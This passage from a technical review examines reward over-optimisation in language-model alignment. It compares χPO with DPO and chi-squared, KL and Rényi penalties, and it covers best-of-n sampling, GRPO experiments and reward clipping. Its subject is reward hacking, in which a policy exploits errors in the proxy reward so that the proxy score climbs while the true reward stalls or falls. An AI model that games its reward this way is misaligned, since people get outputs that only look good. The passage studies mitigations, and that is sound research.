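where n is the number of comparisons, R the largest true reward, V the largest gap the policy can express, and C the average of L under the target policy, which equals 1 + χ². The bound therefore depends on how well the data cover the target policy, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on coverage of every policy it might learn. *SquareχPO* (2025), which develops a robust, privacy-preserving version of the method, attributes this advantage to the extra L in the formula.

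The guarantee doesn't extend to heavy-tailed rewards, because R must be finite. Even with R = 5, the factor exp(2R) is about 22,000. The guarantee also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if people's preferences don't follow any reward, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on coverage of the target policy.

They tested χPO with Pythia 1B on summarizing forum posts. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with baseline summaries, and the table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

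| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, with β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is smaller than the standard error. χPO's advantage appears when training is longer or β is smaller. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds the chi-squared term on top of a KL term of the same weight. DPO's decline is not unusual. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

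### From the proxy reward to the true reward

Limiting the proxy reward does not by itself stop the true reward from falling. Chi-squared divergence is useful here because it also limits how much worse the fitted reward's errors can become as the policy changes. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average size of the error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error under π0).

Huang and colleagues use a version of this inequality for reward gaps. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response that the fitted reward overrates by 1,000, the root-mean-square error is 1. A policy that produces this response 1 per cent of the time has an average error of 10. Its chi-squared divergence is 100, so the inequality limits the average error to 10.05, just above the true value of 10.

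Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the same idea into a lower limit on the true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. If ρ is positive, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)],

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.52.

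If the previous example also includes a true reward with standard deviation 1 that is independent of the error, the correlation is 0.71. The policy that produces the overrated response 1 per cent of the time raises proxy reward by 7.07 standard deviations, and the term subtracted for divergence is also 7.07. The guaranteed gain in true reward is therefore zero, which is correct because the entire rise in proxy reward is error.

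This result doesn't require bounded rewards or a Bradley-Terry model, but both rewards must have finite variance. A developer can't calculate the correlation without observing the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, notes that the recommended penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference policy when the correlation is weak.

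Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the penalties experimentally. In their language-model test, a small reward model supplied the proxy reward and a larger one supplied the gold score. With the best weight for each penalty, the median gold score over five runs was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16. In three of four other environments, including simulated traffic control and insulin dosing, the best chi-squared penalty beat the best KL penalty.

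### The 2026 reward guarantee and best-of-n

For sub-Weibull rewards, Zhang and colleagues use their decorrelation lemma to limit the rise in average proxy reward under any policy to

K · (2^(1/θ)·[D + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where D is the Rényi divergence from the reference policy, K the scale of the reward after subtracting its mean, and c a constant that depends on α and θ. Since the limit is finite for any finite D, it rules out unlimited proxy reward at a fixed divergence.

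However, the new bound doesn't shrink to zero with the divergence. At order 2 with θ = 1/2, it is 8.9K even when the two policies are identical and the actual rise is zero. With the larger shift that the published proof of the lemma requires, it is 335K. For small divergences, Cauchy-Schwarz gives a better bound of σ√(exp(D) − 1), which does shrink to zero. If σ equals K, the new bound is smaller than the Cauchy-Schwarz one only when D exceeds about 14 nats.

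Zhang and colleagues apply the guarantee to best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If u is the share of responses that score below a given response, best-of-n makes that response n·u^(n−1) times as likely, assuming no ties. No response can therefore become more than n times as likely, and the Rényi divergence is

(1/(α − 1)) · ln(n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)),

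which is at most ln n. For n = 100, it is 3.9 nats at order 2, compared with a KL divergence of 3.6.

The proxy reward therefore grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ), the same rate as in the earlier maximal inequality. The constants are again large. For 100 responses with the tail exp(−√x), the proxy reward rises by 26.5, but the theorem's bound on this rise is about 450 even with the smaller shift. The maximal inequality gives a bound of 86 on the highest score.

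Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n doesn't suffer severe catastrophic Goodhart under sub-Weibull rewards. This holds for the proxy reward, but the true reward can still return to its starting level, as it does when developers keep only responses that score above a high threshold. Suppose the true reward is standard normal and the independent error has the tail exp(−√x). At n = 10,000, the chosen response has an average error of about 97 and an average true reward of about 0.06. At n = 1,000,000, the averages are about 209 and 0.04, so the extra sampling mostly increases the error.

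*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) found a milder form of this problem with real reward models. On two preference datasets, the gap between proxy and gold scores widened as n increased. The gap can widen without heavy tails, because selection favours errors even when they are light-tailed.

### The 2026 policy experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, after fine-tuning it on example conversations. The proxy reward came from a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on the HH comparisons. The gold score came from a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, which they did not use in training.

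They trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each group had four responses of up to 128 tokens. Training lasted up to 1,500 steps, and they evaluated the policy on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps.

They created heavy tails by standardising the proxy scores and applying the earlier power transformation, with powers of 1, 6, 8 and 10. If the original scores are sub-Gaussian, these powers give sub-Weibull indices of 2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. They kept β at 1 and varied the order α from 1 (KL) to 10.

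| Penalty | Gold score at powers 6, 8 and 10 | Gold score as the proxy reward rises |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Rises, then collapses as divergence grows | Rises, then falls |
| Rényi, orders 2 to 10 | Usually rises, then levels off | Mostly keeps rising |

The results match the theory, but holding β fixed makes the comparison unfair to KL. Rényi divergence never decreases as α grows, so the same β penalises a given policy more at higher orders. If a policy shifts a normal distribution without changing its width, the order-α divergence is exactly α times the KL divergence, so an order-10 penalty with β = 1 acts like a KL penalty with β = 10. A fair test would tune β separately for each order, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for their penalties, and compare the best gold scores.

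The tails were also artificial, and the transformation changed more than the tails. At power 8, a score of 0.2 becomes almost 0 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.17, while a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The policy therefore gets little reward for improving an ordinary response, which could make training worse even if no response were badly overrated.

The published check on the transformed scores mostly measures the tail of low scores, but catastrophic Goodhart depends on the tail of high scores, which a policy exploits. The MGF at negative values of t measures the low tail. Zhang and colleagues report that at t = −0.4 and power 8, the sample MGF was about 3.2 million times as large as before the transformation. The slope of the logarithm of the MGF at that point was −47.5, so the result was dominated by scores near −47.5, which were only about −1.6 before the transformation.

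GRPO may also have limited the effect of extreme rewards. In its standard form, it divides each reward's deviation from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. With four responses, the result can't exceed about 1.7, however extreme the reward. If the experiments kept this step, the training signal was bounded, so the collapse under KL can't have come from the unbounded rewards in the theory.

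The divergence measurements are uncertain too, because Zhang and colleagues estimated Rényi divergence on 16 prompts. At high orders, the divergence depends mainly on the largest probability ratios, which a small sample can easily miss.

In a further test, they added random noise from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution to the proxy reward instead of transforming it. The gold score again rose and levelled off, but they report results only for orders 2 to 10, so there is no KL run for comparison. The noise also averages zero for every response. If it is redrawn for each evaluation, it can destabilise training but gives the policy no overrated responses to exploit.

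Zhang and colleagues report the same contrast between KL and Rényi penalties when the policy is trained to find weaknesses in a reward model. No one else seems to have published a replication of their experiments. The two earlier comparisons of chi-squared and KL penalties offer some support, but neither used a reward known to be heavy-tailed. In their language-model tests, the differences were also small when the settings were well chosen.

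### Bounded rewards

A simpler remedy is to bound the reward itself. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart even with an ordinary KL penalty. Developers can clip each score or pass it through a bounded function, without estimating a Rényi divergence or choosing its order.

The bound must apply to the reward of each response. Kwa and colleagues warn against applying a bounded function, such as σ, to the average reward instead. In the catastrophic Goodhart example, the policy raises the average reward enough to bring σ almost exactly to 1, so it gains almost nothing by improving its other responses. Its best strategy is then to keep the divergence near zero, which leaves the true reward near its starting level.

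Clipping doesn't remove smaller errors, and optimizing under a weak KL penalty can still magnify them. If scores lie between −10 and 10 and β = 1, the best policy under KL can make a response up to exp(20), or about 485 million, times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under the penalty in χPO, the limit is 21 times. Developers can combine clipping, which limits how much one overrated response can add to the reward, with χPO's chi-squared term, which limits how common that response can become.
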